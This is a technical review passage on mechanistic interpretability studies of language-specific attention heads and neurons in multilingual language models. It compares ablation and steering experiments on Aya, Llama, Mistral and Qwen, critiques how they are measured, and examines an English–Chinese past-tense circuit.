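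Liu and colleagues first identify "language-general" heads, which rank in the top 4 per cent for every tested language in Aya-23-8B, or the top 19 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. These make up about 1 per cent of all heads in Aya and 5 per cent in Llama. After excluding them, Liu and colleagues take the top 2 per cent for each language, about 20 heads in Aya, and call these language-specific. A head can meet this definition even if it ranks highly for many languages. For example, a head in the top 2 per cent for nine of Aya's ten test languages, but just outside the top 4 per cent for the tenth, would count as specific to each of the nine.

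### What the selected heads do to perplexity

Liu and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the selected heads matter. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the languages they tested, with the model intact, without randomly chosen heads, and without an equal number of heads selected for the language.

| Model | Language | Intact | Without random heads | Without selected heads | Rise over intact |
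|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 | 17% |
| Aya-23-8B | Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 | 63% |
| Aya-23-8B | Spanish | 4.22 | 4.36 | 6.60 | 56% |
| Aya-23-8B | Greek | 6.66 | 6.78 | 8.04 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 | 117% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Greek | 4.78 | 4.89 | 6.81 | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 | 13% |
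| Mistral-7B | Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | Greek | 2.73 | 2.76 | 3.41 | 25% |

Removing random heads never raises perplexity by as much as 5 per cent. In all three models, removing a language's own heads does the least harm for English. Similarly, LAPE finds few English neurons. LAHIS selects heads mostly in the lower layers, and Liu and colleagues do not report drawing the random heads from the same layers, so part of the difference between removing selected and random heads could come from depth.

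To test whether the damage is specific, Liu and colleagues built a matrix in which each row is the language whose heads they removed and each column is the language whose perplexity they then measured. The darkest cells lie along the diagonal, and they conclude that almost every language is harmed most by removing its own heads. This conclusion compares cells within a column, so it means, for example, that removing the Chinese heads harms Chinese more than removing the Hindi heads does.

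Rises in perplexity are a poor measure for comparisons within a row, such as whether disabling the Chinese heads harms Chinese more than Japanese. Perplexity is exponential in the loss, so the same increase in loss raises perplexity more in a language with a higher starting value. An increase of 0.1 nats per token would raise Aya's perplexity by 0.30 in Hindi, where it starts at 2.89, and by 1.18 in Portuguese, where it starts at 11.2. The selectivity score for neurons in the previous section avoids this problem by using differences in loss.

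### Heads that every language needs

To test the language-general heads, Liu and colleagues had the models summarize 500 news articles per language. Instead of perplexity, they used BERTScore, which compares a summary's word vectors with those of a reference summary. Removing these heads lowered Aya's average score from 78.5 to 66.2, while removing as many random heads lowered it only to 77.7. Llama's average fell from 66.3 to 49.6, while removing random heads gave 66.8. Removing the language-general heads also made some of the output repetitive or meaningless.

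The heads matter more for some languages than for others. In Aya, the Indonesian score dropped by 20.4 points and the Hindi score by 1.7. In Llama, the Vietnamese score dropped by 32.7 points and the Portuguese score by 5.2. Evidently, a head can rank near the top for a language by its estimated effect on Wikipedia text and still matter little for summaries in that language.

### English heads and the language of the output

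Mistral-7B often summarises a non-English article in English, even when the instruction is in the article's language. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by switching off the heads that rank highest for English, using 5 per cent for Spanish and Vietnamese articles and 1 per cent for Hindi, Japanese and Thai ones. They tested 100 articles per language:

| Language of the article | Summaries in that language, before | After | BERTScore before | After |
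|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Vietnamese | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |

The better scores probably come more from the change of language than from better summarising, because an English summary scores poorly against a Vietnamese reference however accurate it is. The score did not change in Japanese, where the model already wrote in the right language. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with random heads, so removing other heads might also stop the model from switching to English.

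The selected heads also affect which language the model reads from. In another experiment, the prompt gave Alice's occupation as "scientist" in Chinese and "teacher" in Hindi, then asked about it in English. The model answered "teacher", but switched to "scientist" when Liu and colleagues strengthened the Chinese heads or weakened the Hindi ones. Across many such prompts, these interventions raised the model's preference for the favoured context by about 10 percentage points. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one that worked best.

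However, a head that determines the output language may not be specific to one language. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) searched for such heads by changing only the target language. One prompt gave five example translations into one language, such as French, and a second gave the same sentences translated into a mixture of other languages. They then copied each head's average activation from the first kind of prompt into a run on the second, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next token. In Gemma 3 12B, only five to ten heads had a large effect. These heads were largely the same for all 20 translation directions, but their output changed with the target language. In a smaller Gemma model, the leading head's output, when projected onto the vocabulary, favours *French* and *Québec* when the target is French, and *Tanzania* and *Kenya*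 when it is Swahili.

Zeroing 1 per cent of these heads left the 12-billion-parameter model unable to write in the target language. Instead, it mixed several languages within a sentence. Translations into English stayed in English but became worse. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to a strong default towards English, which the heads have to override for any other target language.

### Retrieval heads in five languages

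Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, start with one function, retrieval (copying a fact from a long text), and then test in how many languages each head performs it. They inserted a sentence into Wikipedia text, such as one about the best thing to do in Beijing, and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. While the model writes its answer, a retrieval head attends most strongly to the token that the model is copying. A head's score is the number of times it does this divided by the number of tokens in the inserted sentence, and they count it as a retrieval head if its average score is at least 0.01.

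They repeated the test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans:

| Model | All heads | Retrieval heads | Used in all five languages | Used in only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 203 | 117 (57.6%) | 27 (13.3%) |
| Phi-3.5 | 1,024 | 212 | 88 (41.5%) | 55 (25.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 183 | 84 (45.9%) | 22 (12.0%) |

Most of the one-language heads in Phi-3.5 are tied to English, and Patel and colleagues suggest that the model's small size and largely English synthetic training data may explain this. They also report that models trained on more non-English text tend roughly to share more heads across languages. The proportion of heads used in all five languages rises with the amount of non-English text, but the proportion used in only one language does not consistently fall, since it is slightly lower in Llama than in Qwen even though Llama was trained on much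 less non-English text.

Because the threshold is low, a tiny difference in scores can make a head count as used in only one language. A head that scores 0.011 in Swahili and 0.009 in the other four languages counts as exclusive to Swahili. The percentages also depend on which languages are tested. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on seven languages, dropping Afrikaans and adding Hindi, Dutch and Arabic, the proportion of shared heads fell and the proportion of exclusive heads rose.

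Masking the 25 highest-scoring retrieval heads for each language lowered Llama's average accuracy on arithmetic problems from 60.7 to 38.9 per cent, while masking random heads lowered it to 52.0 per cent. This does not establish that heads exclusive to one language are necessary for that language, because each set of 25 can include shared heads and the experiment did not test one language's set on another language. The masking also may not have fully removed the heads' effect. Patel and colleagues describe setting all of a head's attention scores to the same large negative number, but softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so the head would average over the whole text instead of contributing nothing.

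They also looked for heads that attend to an English fact while the model writes it in another language. To find the heads for English, they used facts in Chinese. Masking the top 25 English heads cut Llama's accuracy on English arithmetic from 73.2 to 3.6 per cent. These problems involve no second language, so the heads evidently do more than the selection test measures.

### What a rise in loss can and cannot identify

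LAHIS has the same problem. A head could rank highly for Thai because it helps with vocabulary or grammar, because it joins the fragments of Thai words that the model has split, or because it responds to the topic, since Wikipedia covers different topics in different languages. Naufil's translated questions at least keep the topic constant.

Inflection is unlikely to explain most of the damage. The largest relative rises in perplexity are in Chinese for Aya, Indonesian for Llama and Thai for Mistral, and verbs in these languages don't change for tense or person. Greek marks person, past tense and three genders, yet its rise is the second smallest in both Aya and Mistral. These percentages are only roughly comparable because models split languages into tokens differently, and a few of the Greek heads could still be essential for agreement. Even so, a head can be important for a language without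 handling tense or agreement endings.

A head's importance for translation doesn't reliably show what the head does. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some of the most important heads attended mainly to the source words, some to labels such as "English" or to colons, and others spread their attention evenly. Brinton and colleagues selected ten heads per target language for their effect on translation, and found that removing them also weakened the model's preference for correct answers on a general knowledge test, with a smaller effect on its preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. Studies also differ on where the heads are. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) places the leading heads for languages with plenty of training data in the middle layers, and those for languages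 with little data near the end, whereas LAHIS finds them mainly in the lower layers of other models.

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a direct test of the grammatical role of four GPT-2 heads that link verbs to their subjects. The test forces these heads to attend from the verb only to the subject, or only to another noun in the sentence. If the model uses the heads to identify the subject, forcing them to attend to the wrong noun should make it continue the sentence as though that noun were the subject, and the effect should be larger than for four random heads. A similar intervention on the heads that LAHIS selects for Spanish could show whether any of them carry the subject's person and number to the verb.

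## What a model writes when a language's neurons are switched off

Tang and colleagues measured the effect of removing neurons on a model's written answers as well as on its loss. They had GPT-4 translate open questions into six languages and gave them to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings for the intact model, after zeroing random neurons, and after zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected for one language:

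| Language of the answers | Intact | Random zeroed | Chinese zeroed | French zeroed | Spanish zeroed | Vietnamese zeroed | Indonesian zeroed | Japanese zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.93 | 3.67 | 3.21 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 2.29 | 2.01 | 2.49 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
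| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 3.21 | 3.49 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.59 | 2.84 | 3.37 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.31 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 1.84 |

The model's writing in each language is rated lowest when that language's own neurons are switched off. The rating for Chinese drops from 4.30 to 2.46 and the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.50, while switching off random neurons never changes a rating by more than 0.26.

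Switching off one language's neurons also worsens answers in other languages. The score for French answers drops to 2.57 without the Spanish neurons, almost as low as without the French ones. On average, a language's score falls by 1.39 points when its own neurons are removed and by 0.63 when another language's are. Shared ancestry explains only part of this. French and Spanish each lose between 0.8 and 1.1 points without the Vietnamese or Indonesian neurons, but only 0.4 to 0.7 without the Chinese or Japanese ones. Vietnamese and Indonesian are unrelated to French and Spanish but use the Latin alphabet, so the pattern fits the evidence that LAPE neurons depend on script. Vietnamese answers show the same pattern, though Indonesian ones do not.

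Perplexity showed much less of this spillover. One likely reason is that perplexity is measured on text written by a person, so the model predicts each word from correct preceding words. When a model writes its own answer, it has to continue from its earlier mistakes.

Le and Li ran a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, and got a different result. Zeroing the Chinese neurons identified by LAPE raised the rating of Chinese answers from 2.37 to 2.67. This model's answers were already poor, so their rating had little room to drop. But in the chat version, zeroing the same neurons lowered the Chinese rating only from 6.83 to 6.73, and zeroing the Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese rating from 7.01 to 7.30. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since Tang and colleagues found that neurons in larger models tend to specialise more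 in a single language.

Zeroing the neurons that CRANE selected did more harm, but again the harm was not very specific to the targeted language. In the chat model, zeroing the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese rating to 4.94, but zeroing the English set lowered it further, to 3.24.

### Four kinds of failure

Tang and colleagues give one example of what goes wrong in an answer, which ratings do not show. The question, in Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China), asks for a climber's feelings on the summit of Everest. The intact model answered fluently in the same script. With its Chinese neurons switched off, it began in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and then repeated its first sentence in English. When it returned to Chinese, it replaced two characters in the mountain's name with the Latin letters *my* and *ma*.

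Text can fail in at least four ways: it can be in the wrong language, use the wrong script, have broken grammar, or lack the content the prompt called for. The Everest answer has the first two problems, but its Chinese sentences are still grammatical and still describe the climber's excitement. The example cannot show whether the model lost any inflection, because Chinese verbs have no endings for tense or person.

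The damage was far greater when Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons that PLND selects and tested the models on summarisation. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both a summary and a reference summary. In Vicuna, the score dropped from 14.2 to 0.83 for French, from 10.4 to 0.24 for Spanish, from 20.8 to 0.42 for Russian and from 61.1 to zero for Chinese. In Mistral, the average over the four languages dropped from 25.8 to 0.21, while switching off random neurons left it at 25.7.

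Zhao and colleagues report that the models no longer produced meaningful content, although a fluent summary in the wrong language would also score close to zero. PLND can select neurons that every language needs, so the models may have lost the ability to write in any language, not only one. A narrower intervention supports that explanation. When the researchers removed only neurons in the final layers and spared those associated with English, the average score in other languages dropped by 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral, and English summaries did not get worse.

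### Raising neurons to change the output language

Llama 2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by raising the neurons of the question's language to their average activation on text in that language. They measured how often the model then answered in the right language, and again had GPT-4 rate the answers:

| Language of the question | Answers in that language, before | After | Rating before | After |
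|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 99% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| French | 73% | 90% | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81% | 93% | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60% | 97% | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% | 99% | 4.16 | 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% | 100% | 2.86 | 2.91 |

The intervention switched more than half of the Indonesian answers from the wrong language to the right one, but raised the average GPT-4 rating by only 0.12. Either GPT-4 barely penalised answers in the wrong language, or the intervention made the content worse, which cancelled most of the gain. In both cases, GPT-4's rating is a poor measure of whether the model used the right language.

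Tang and colleagues also had the model answer a Spanish question in Chinese by switching off the Spanish neurons and raising the activation of the Chinese ones. The model gave fluent advice on time management, although its first word was the English "Time".

Kojima and colleagues tested whether neurons can determine which language a model writes in. They set the 2,000 neurons they had selected for a language to their median values on text in that language, and had each model write 100 texts from an empty prompt. An automatic classifier, fastText, identified the language of each text. In the smallest version of XGLM, a multilingual model, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9.3 to 88.3 per cent, averaged over six languages. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it rose only from 14.5 to 35.7 per cent, and the share for French reached 7 per cent.

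The same intervention had a larger effect on Llama 2 in translation. Kojima and colleagues asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming one, and scored the results with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. With the German neurons fixed, the German share of Llama 2's output rose from 0 to 66 per cent and its BLEU score from 2.6 to 17.7. Fixing these neurons can also change a model's language without making it perform the task. BLOOM switched to German in 56 per cent of cases, but its BLEU score stayed at 1.3 because it wrote text unrelated to the source sentence or repeated the English. XGLM tended to output the word *Deutsch*.

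An explicit instruction usually overrides the effect of the neurons. When the prompt asked for German, fixing the French neurons produced French in only 3 per cent of cases. Fixing the German neurons under this prompt made the translations worse, lowering BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4, although nearly all of the output was already in German. Holding 2,000 neurons at constant values evidently removes some information the model needs to translate. Chinese was the one exception. When the prompt asked for Japanese, fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese in 96 per cent of cases, which Kojima and colleagues attribute to the similar activity of Chinese and Japanese neurons in Llama 2.

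Raising the number of fixed neurons to between 1,000 and 10,000 generally made the model write in the target language more often, but raising it further reduced the quality of the text until the sentences became incoherent.

### Adding and multiplying activations

*Language Arithmetics* tests a gentler intervention on Llama 3.1 8B in 21 languages. Instead of replacing a target-language neuron's activation with a fixed number, the researchers add its average for that language:

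$$a_{t,u} \leftarrow a_{t,u} + b_u$$

where $a_{t,u}$ is the activation of neuron $u$ at token $t$ and $b_u$ is its average on text in the target language. The sum still varies from token to token, whereas a fixed value erases that variation. They also multiply the activations of the source language's neurons by zero.

The test consists of six short questions, such as "What is your name?", in each of the 21 languages. The model succeeds if fastText classifies its answer as being in the target language. The researchers also compare a third method, which adds the difference between the average activations on the target language and on the other 20. These are the success rates with the largest neuron sets they tried, based on the lowest 5 per cent of LAPE scores:

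| Change to the target language's neurons | Target neurons only | Source neurons also set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference from other languages | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Zeroing the source language's neurons adds 10 to 14 percentage points in each case, but the best method still fails nearly half the time. It works best for languages with plenty of training data, such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German.

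The paper's examples of success are short, fluent sentences. When asked in Russian where it was from, the model answered "I come from Germany" in German, and when asked its name in French, it gave a Korean name in a Korean sentence. The verb in the German answer, *komme*, has the correct first-person ending. The neurons seem to select the language, while the rest of the model supplies suitable words and grammar, but these examples do not show how often the grammar is wrong. According to the paper, the fluency of the forced output needs more rigorous testing, especially in languages with little training data.

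### Languages a model falls back to

The same researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 70 questions in English and suppressed the neurons of more and more languages:

| Languages suppressed | Languages the model switched to |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | Mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
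| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

The paper interprets this as a fallback mechanism, in which the model switches to the next most probable language when it cannot use the most probable one. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, has a slightly different order. Thai and Vietnamese were not among the 21 languages, so the researchers had no Thai or Vietnamese neurons to suppress. Some answers stayed in English, Spanish or French throughout.

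The researchers suppressed the neurons by setting them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, because ablating them (setting them to zero) did not have the desired effect. The activation function in these models never goes below about −0.28, so if the researchers changed its output, as their description suggests, they forced the neurons to values that no text could produce. The experiment shows which languages remain likely under this intervention, but not that the model needs its English neurons to write English. The small effect of zeroing agrees with the loss measurements, in which zeroing the English neurons of Llama 3.1 8B barely changed its predictions on English text.

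A model can also switch languages without any intervention. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on prompts in 15 languages and used fastText to identify the language of each line of its responses. On average, 36.5 per cent of responses were entirely in the right language. The rate was 99.5 per cent for English and 8 per cent for Hindi.

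They then replaced the first wrong-language token in each faulty response with the token that a version of the model trained on multilingual instructions chose for the same prompt. This raised the average from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent. A single token can evidently determine the language of much of the text that follows. An ablation that shifts the model only slightly towards English at one position might therefore turn a whole answer into English, even if the model could still write the original language well.

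Nie and colleagues ranked neurons at these positions by how much each raised the probability of the wrong-language token. They found that editing only 100 neurons greatly reduced the switching without harming the model's general competence or fluency.

### Whether editing neurons improves weaker languages

If a model's competence in a language depended on these neurons, strengthening them might improve its performance in languages with little training data. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them on the same task in another language with that language's neurons set to their average, a high value (the 90th percentile), a low value (the 10th percentile) or zero.

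The first task, XNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Llama's accuracy in Urdu was 70.0 per cent without intervention and 70.4 with LAPE's Urdu neurons set to their average. In Vietnamese it dropped from 80.5 to 79.5. None of the interventions improved the results consistently. Training the selected neurons further did not help either, and training random neurons gave similar results. But that comparison is not very sensitive, because the researchers also trained the attention layers each time, which may have been enough for the task.

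Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also take part in solving the task, so that overwriting them destroys useful information. They also conclude that zeroing the neurons raises perplexity without a matching loss in task performance. This holds for XNLI, where zeroing LAPE neurons cost at most 1.5 points, but not for their second task, XQuAD, in which the answer is a phrase from a passage. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one:

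| Model | Language | Intact | LAPE neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 73.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Hindi | 64.1 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Chinese | 77.5 | 63.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 74.6 | 45.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | Hindi | 66.9 | 51.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | Chinese | 74.9 | 53.3 |

The two tasks may differ because XNLI requires only one of three labels, while in XQuAD the exact form of the answer also matters. When Mondal and colleagues set Llama's Chinese neurons to the 90th percentile, exact matches dropped from 56 to 3 per cent. F1 dropped only from 77.5 to 56.1, so many answers must still have contained part of the right phrase. The scores do not show whether the rest was missing, in other characters or surrounded by extra words.

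*Language Arithmetics* reports more favourable results than Mondal and colleagues. Adding activations mostly improved translation and question answering or left them unchanged, with gains of up to 10 to 20 per cent. Results on multiple-choice reading and XNLI were mixed. The paper attributes the difference from the earlier findings to using a gentler intervention, testing a wider range of languages and not training on the tasks.

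The lack of training probably matters most. Without it, Llama 3.1 scored 13.0 per cent on XNLI in Urdu and 28.9 per cent in Hindi, both below the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Hindi and Urdu scores improved after raising the activation of almost any language's neurons, which the paper suggests may be due to neurons with several functions. A simpler explanation for the XNLI gains is that many different disturbances could make the model give valid answers more often. Mondal and colleagues started from trained models, and their Llama models already scored 70 per cent or more, so such gains were not available.

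Zhao and colleagues did improve performance by training PLND neurons on 400 documents in a language. Averaged over four tasks, Mistral's score rose from 25.6 to 28.5 in Thai and from 15.1 to 16.9 in Swahili, whereas training random neurons had no such effect. But the English score also rose, from 41.1 to 44.6, without any English training text. This gain was larger than in any of the four low-resource languages tested, so the benefit was not specific to the training language. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) responds to Mondal and colleagues' negative result by looking instead at neurons that languages share, and uses the overlap to choose an intermediate language for the task.

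### Which failures the measures can detect

The measures in these experiments differ in how well they register the four kinds of failure:

| Measure | Wrong language | Wrong script | Broken grammar | Lost content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language classifier | Yes | Only if it has separate labels for the scripts | No | No |
| Overlap with a reference (BLEU, ROUGE-L) | Lower score, cause unclear | Lower score, cause unclear | Slightly lower score, cause unclear | Lower score, cause unclear |
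| Rating by GPT-4 | Poorly | Not tested | Not tested | Probably, cause unclear |
| Accuracy with fixed answer choices | No | No | No | Yes |

A language classifier can give very poor text the right label. XGLM, with its Spanish neurons fixed, produced a list of South American countries that repeated several names. A classifier can label this text Spanish, although the list has no verb and hardly any grammar. The standard fastText classifier also uses one label for both Chinese scripts, so it would miss a change from Simplified to Traditional characters. Line-by-line classification, as Nie and colleagues use it, can miss a single foreign word, like the English "Time" in the Chinese answer.

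Scores that compare a model's text with a reference are only weakly sensitive to grammar. Writing *habla* ("speaks") instead of *hablo* ("I speak") counts as one wrong word, and so does an acceptable synonym that the reference doesn't use. A multiple-choice test shows whether the model can still find the right answer, but it cannot reveal wrong verb endings because the model writes no sentences.

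No study appears to have switched off neurons selected for a language and then counted inflection errors. Such a test would have to give the model a subject such as *yo* ("I") and compare the probabilities of the correct verb form, *hablo*, and an incorrect one, *habla*, before and after the neurons are switched off. If both became less likely by the same factor, the model would have lost some of its tendency to write Spanish but not its ability to make the verb agree with its subject.

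The closest experiments select neurons by grammar instead of by language. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies 5,228 neurons, about 1.1 per cent of the total, that distinguish parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted next word in 41.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent for random neurons. These neurons therefore strongly influence sentence structure, but the changes are not necessarily errors, since many sentences can continue with either a noun or a verb. A change from *walked* to *walks* would not be counted, because both are verbs.

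*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* comes closer to measuring errors because it tests whether a model prefers acceptable sentences to unacceptable ones. Without priming from another language, zeroing the model's "grammar neurons" in both the attention and feed-forward parts lowered accuracy by only about 3 per cent. The attention neurons mattered slightly more than the feed-forward ones.

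*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) has the best control for general damage. The researchers studied neurons whose values are distributed very differently from a bell curve. They intervened on the top 1 per cent of these in each layer, and only where the input to the activation function was negative. To raise perplexity by the same amount in a control, they had to disturb about 20 per cent of the most ordinary neurons in Qwen, 35 per cent in Llama and 50 per cent in Mistral. The first intervention still did more harm on tests of grammar. An experiment on Spanish or French neurons would need the same kind of control to distinguish a loss of verb endings from a general decline in the model's predictions.

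## The past-tense circuit in English and Chinese

Zhang and colleagues found the clearest candidate for a grammar-specific component by giving a small model the same sentence in English and in Chinese. The English version calls for a past-tense verb, while the Chinese version calls for the plain verb again. They compared which attention heads were active in each language, removed heads and feed-forward layers, and looked at which verb forms the model still ranked highly, which directly tests whether it prefers *visited* to *visit*.

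The study appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and at the ICLR conference in 2025. The published version calls it a focused case study, acknowledges that it covers one pair of languages and a few phenomena, and specifies that all the ablations are zero ablations. The results for tense are unchanged from the preprint, including some figures that are inconsistent with each other.

### A baseline without inflection

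Zhang and colleagues began with a name-completion task to see how much circuits overlap when two languages require the same computation. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", which needs no inflection in either English or Chinese. Earlier work had found a circuit for this task in GPT-2. Some attention heads detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

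BLOOM-560M (560 million parameters) ranked the right name above the wrong one in every English sentence and in 95 per cent of the Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 examples per language and measured each attention head's activation frequency, which is how often its contribution to the residual stream exceeded a threshold. Across all heads, the correlation in activation frequency was 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the task, but only 0.48 between English name completion and the unrelated English past-tense task described below. Path patching confirmed that most of the shared heads perform the same function in both languages.

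A correlation of 0.48 is fairly high for two tasks with little in common. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some heads are important for many tasks. This would raise any such correlation, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.48 is better evidence of sharing than the 0.72 alone. The researchers do not report a correlation between the English and Chinese versions of the tense task, which would have shown how much the overlap drops when only one of the languages inflects the verb.

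Such similarity does not require training on both languages. The English model GPT2-small and a Chinese-only model with the same architecture solve the name task with largely the same kinds of heads. The one difference is that the English model has heads that lower the scores of names in general, while the Chinese model has a head that lowers the score of the repeated name.

### The tense task

For tense, Zhang and colleagues wrote two templates in each language. With *visit* as the verb, they look like this:

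| Language | Ending in the past | Ending in the present |
|---|---|---|
| English | Now I visit. Yesterday I also *visited*. | Yesterday I visited. Now I also *visit*. |
| Chinese | 现在我参观。昨天我也*参观*。 | 昨天我参观。现在我也*参观*。 |

The model has to predict the word in italics. The researchers took regular verbs from an existing English dataset, translated them into Chinese and had native speakers check the translations. They kept 62 verbs that are single tokens in both languages. The model therefore has to predict *visited*, a separate entry in its vocabulary, rather than attach *-ed* to *visit*.

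They used two measures. For $N$ verbs in the template that ends in the past,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[P(\text{past}_i) > P(\text{present}_i)\right]$$

$$\text{zero-rank rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{past}_i = \arg\max_w P(w)\right]$$

where $w$ ranges over the whole vocabulary. Accuracy requires only that the model prefer the past form to the present form, while the zero-rank rate requires the past form to beat every other token. Only the zero-rank rate is available for Chinese, where the two forms are the same token.

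Path patching also requires two different forms, so Zhang and colleagues used it only on the English sentences. They compared the languages by activation frequency, which does not require a minimal pair.

| Model | Language | Accuracy, past | Accuracy, present | Zero-rank rate, past | Zero-rank rate, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | English | 90.3% | 51.6% | 80.7% | 37.1% |
| BLOOM-560M | Chinese | – | – | 12.9% | 1.6% |
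| Qwen2-0.5B-instruct | English | 96.8% | 69.4% | 58.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2-0.5B-instruct | Chinese | – | – | 25.9% | 21.0% |

BLOOM did well in English but rarely ranked the right Chinese verb first, so the researchers switched to Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, a half-billion-parameter model with a strong focus on both languages. The correlations for name completion and the results on tense therefore come from different models. The published version adds a diagram of the name-completion circuit in Qwen but doesn't report correlations for it.

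In Qwen, the English and Chinese tasks share several active heads in the early layers and far fewer in the later ones. Around layers 19 and 20, almost no head is frequently active on the Chinese task. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the later-layer heads active on the English task handle the inflection, and they examined what individual heads do.

### Copy heads and past-tense heads

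In path patching, swapping the activations of two heads in layer 19, 19.4 and 19.5, had the largest effect on the model's final scores. When the researchers mapped the heads' output to vocabulary tokens, the top tokens were *was*, *were* and the past forms of verbs unrelated to the prompt. These "past-tense heads" seem to promote the past tense in general rather than a specific verb. Head 19.4 is often active on the English task but rarely on the Chinese one.

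However, the two English templates differ in more than the tense of the answer. One contains *visit* and the other *visited*, so a head could respond to the form of the earlier verb as well as to the word "Yesterday" just before the gap. A pair such as "Now I visit. Yesterday I also" and "Now I visit. Today I also" would keep the earlier verb constant.

Some part of the model must also determine which verb to use. Path patching would miss a head that promotes *visit* and *visited* equally, so Zhang and colleagues projected every head's output onto the vocabulary and added up how strongly it promoted the tested verbs. Three heads in layer 21 (21.3, 21.4 and 21.13) stood out.

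They call these "copy heads", but the heads promote not only the word in the prompt but also other forms of the verb, similarly spelled words, synonyms and even antonyms. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* distinguishes "concept heads", which represent a word's meaning, from "token heads", which represent how it is written. The words that Qwen's copy heads promote suggest that these heads represent both.

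The researchers then set each group of heads to zero and measured how far the verbs moved in the model's ranking of all possible next tokens. The figures are averages:

| Heads set to zero | Correct English past form | English present-tense forms | Correct Chinese verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13) | Down 142 places | Down 221 places | Down 202 places |
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5) | Little change | Up 83 places | Up 5 places |

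The model needs the copy heads in both languages. Without them, its most probable words for the English sentence are still mostly past-tense verbs, but not the verb it should repeat. The model must therefore handle tense and the choice of verb at least partly in different places.

Zhang and colleagues also infer from the table's first row that the past-tense heads, which they left intact in that ablation, were still suppressing the present-tense forms. The difference between 142 and 221 places is weak evidence for this. The correct past form starts near the top of the ranking, where scores are usually far apart, while the present form starts lower, where many more tokens have similar scores. The same drop in score can therefore move the present form down more places.

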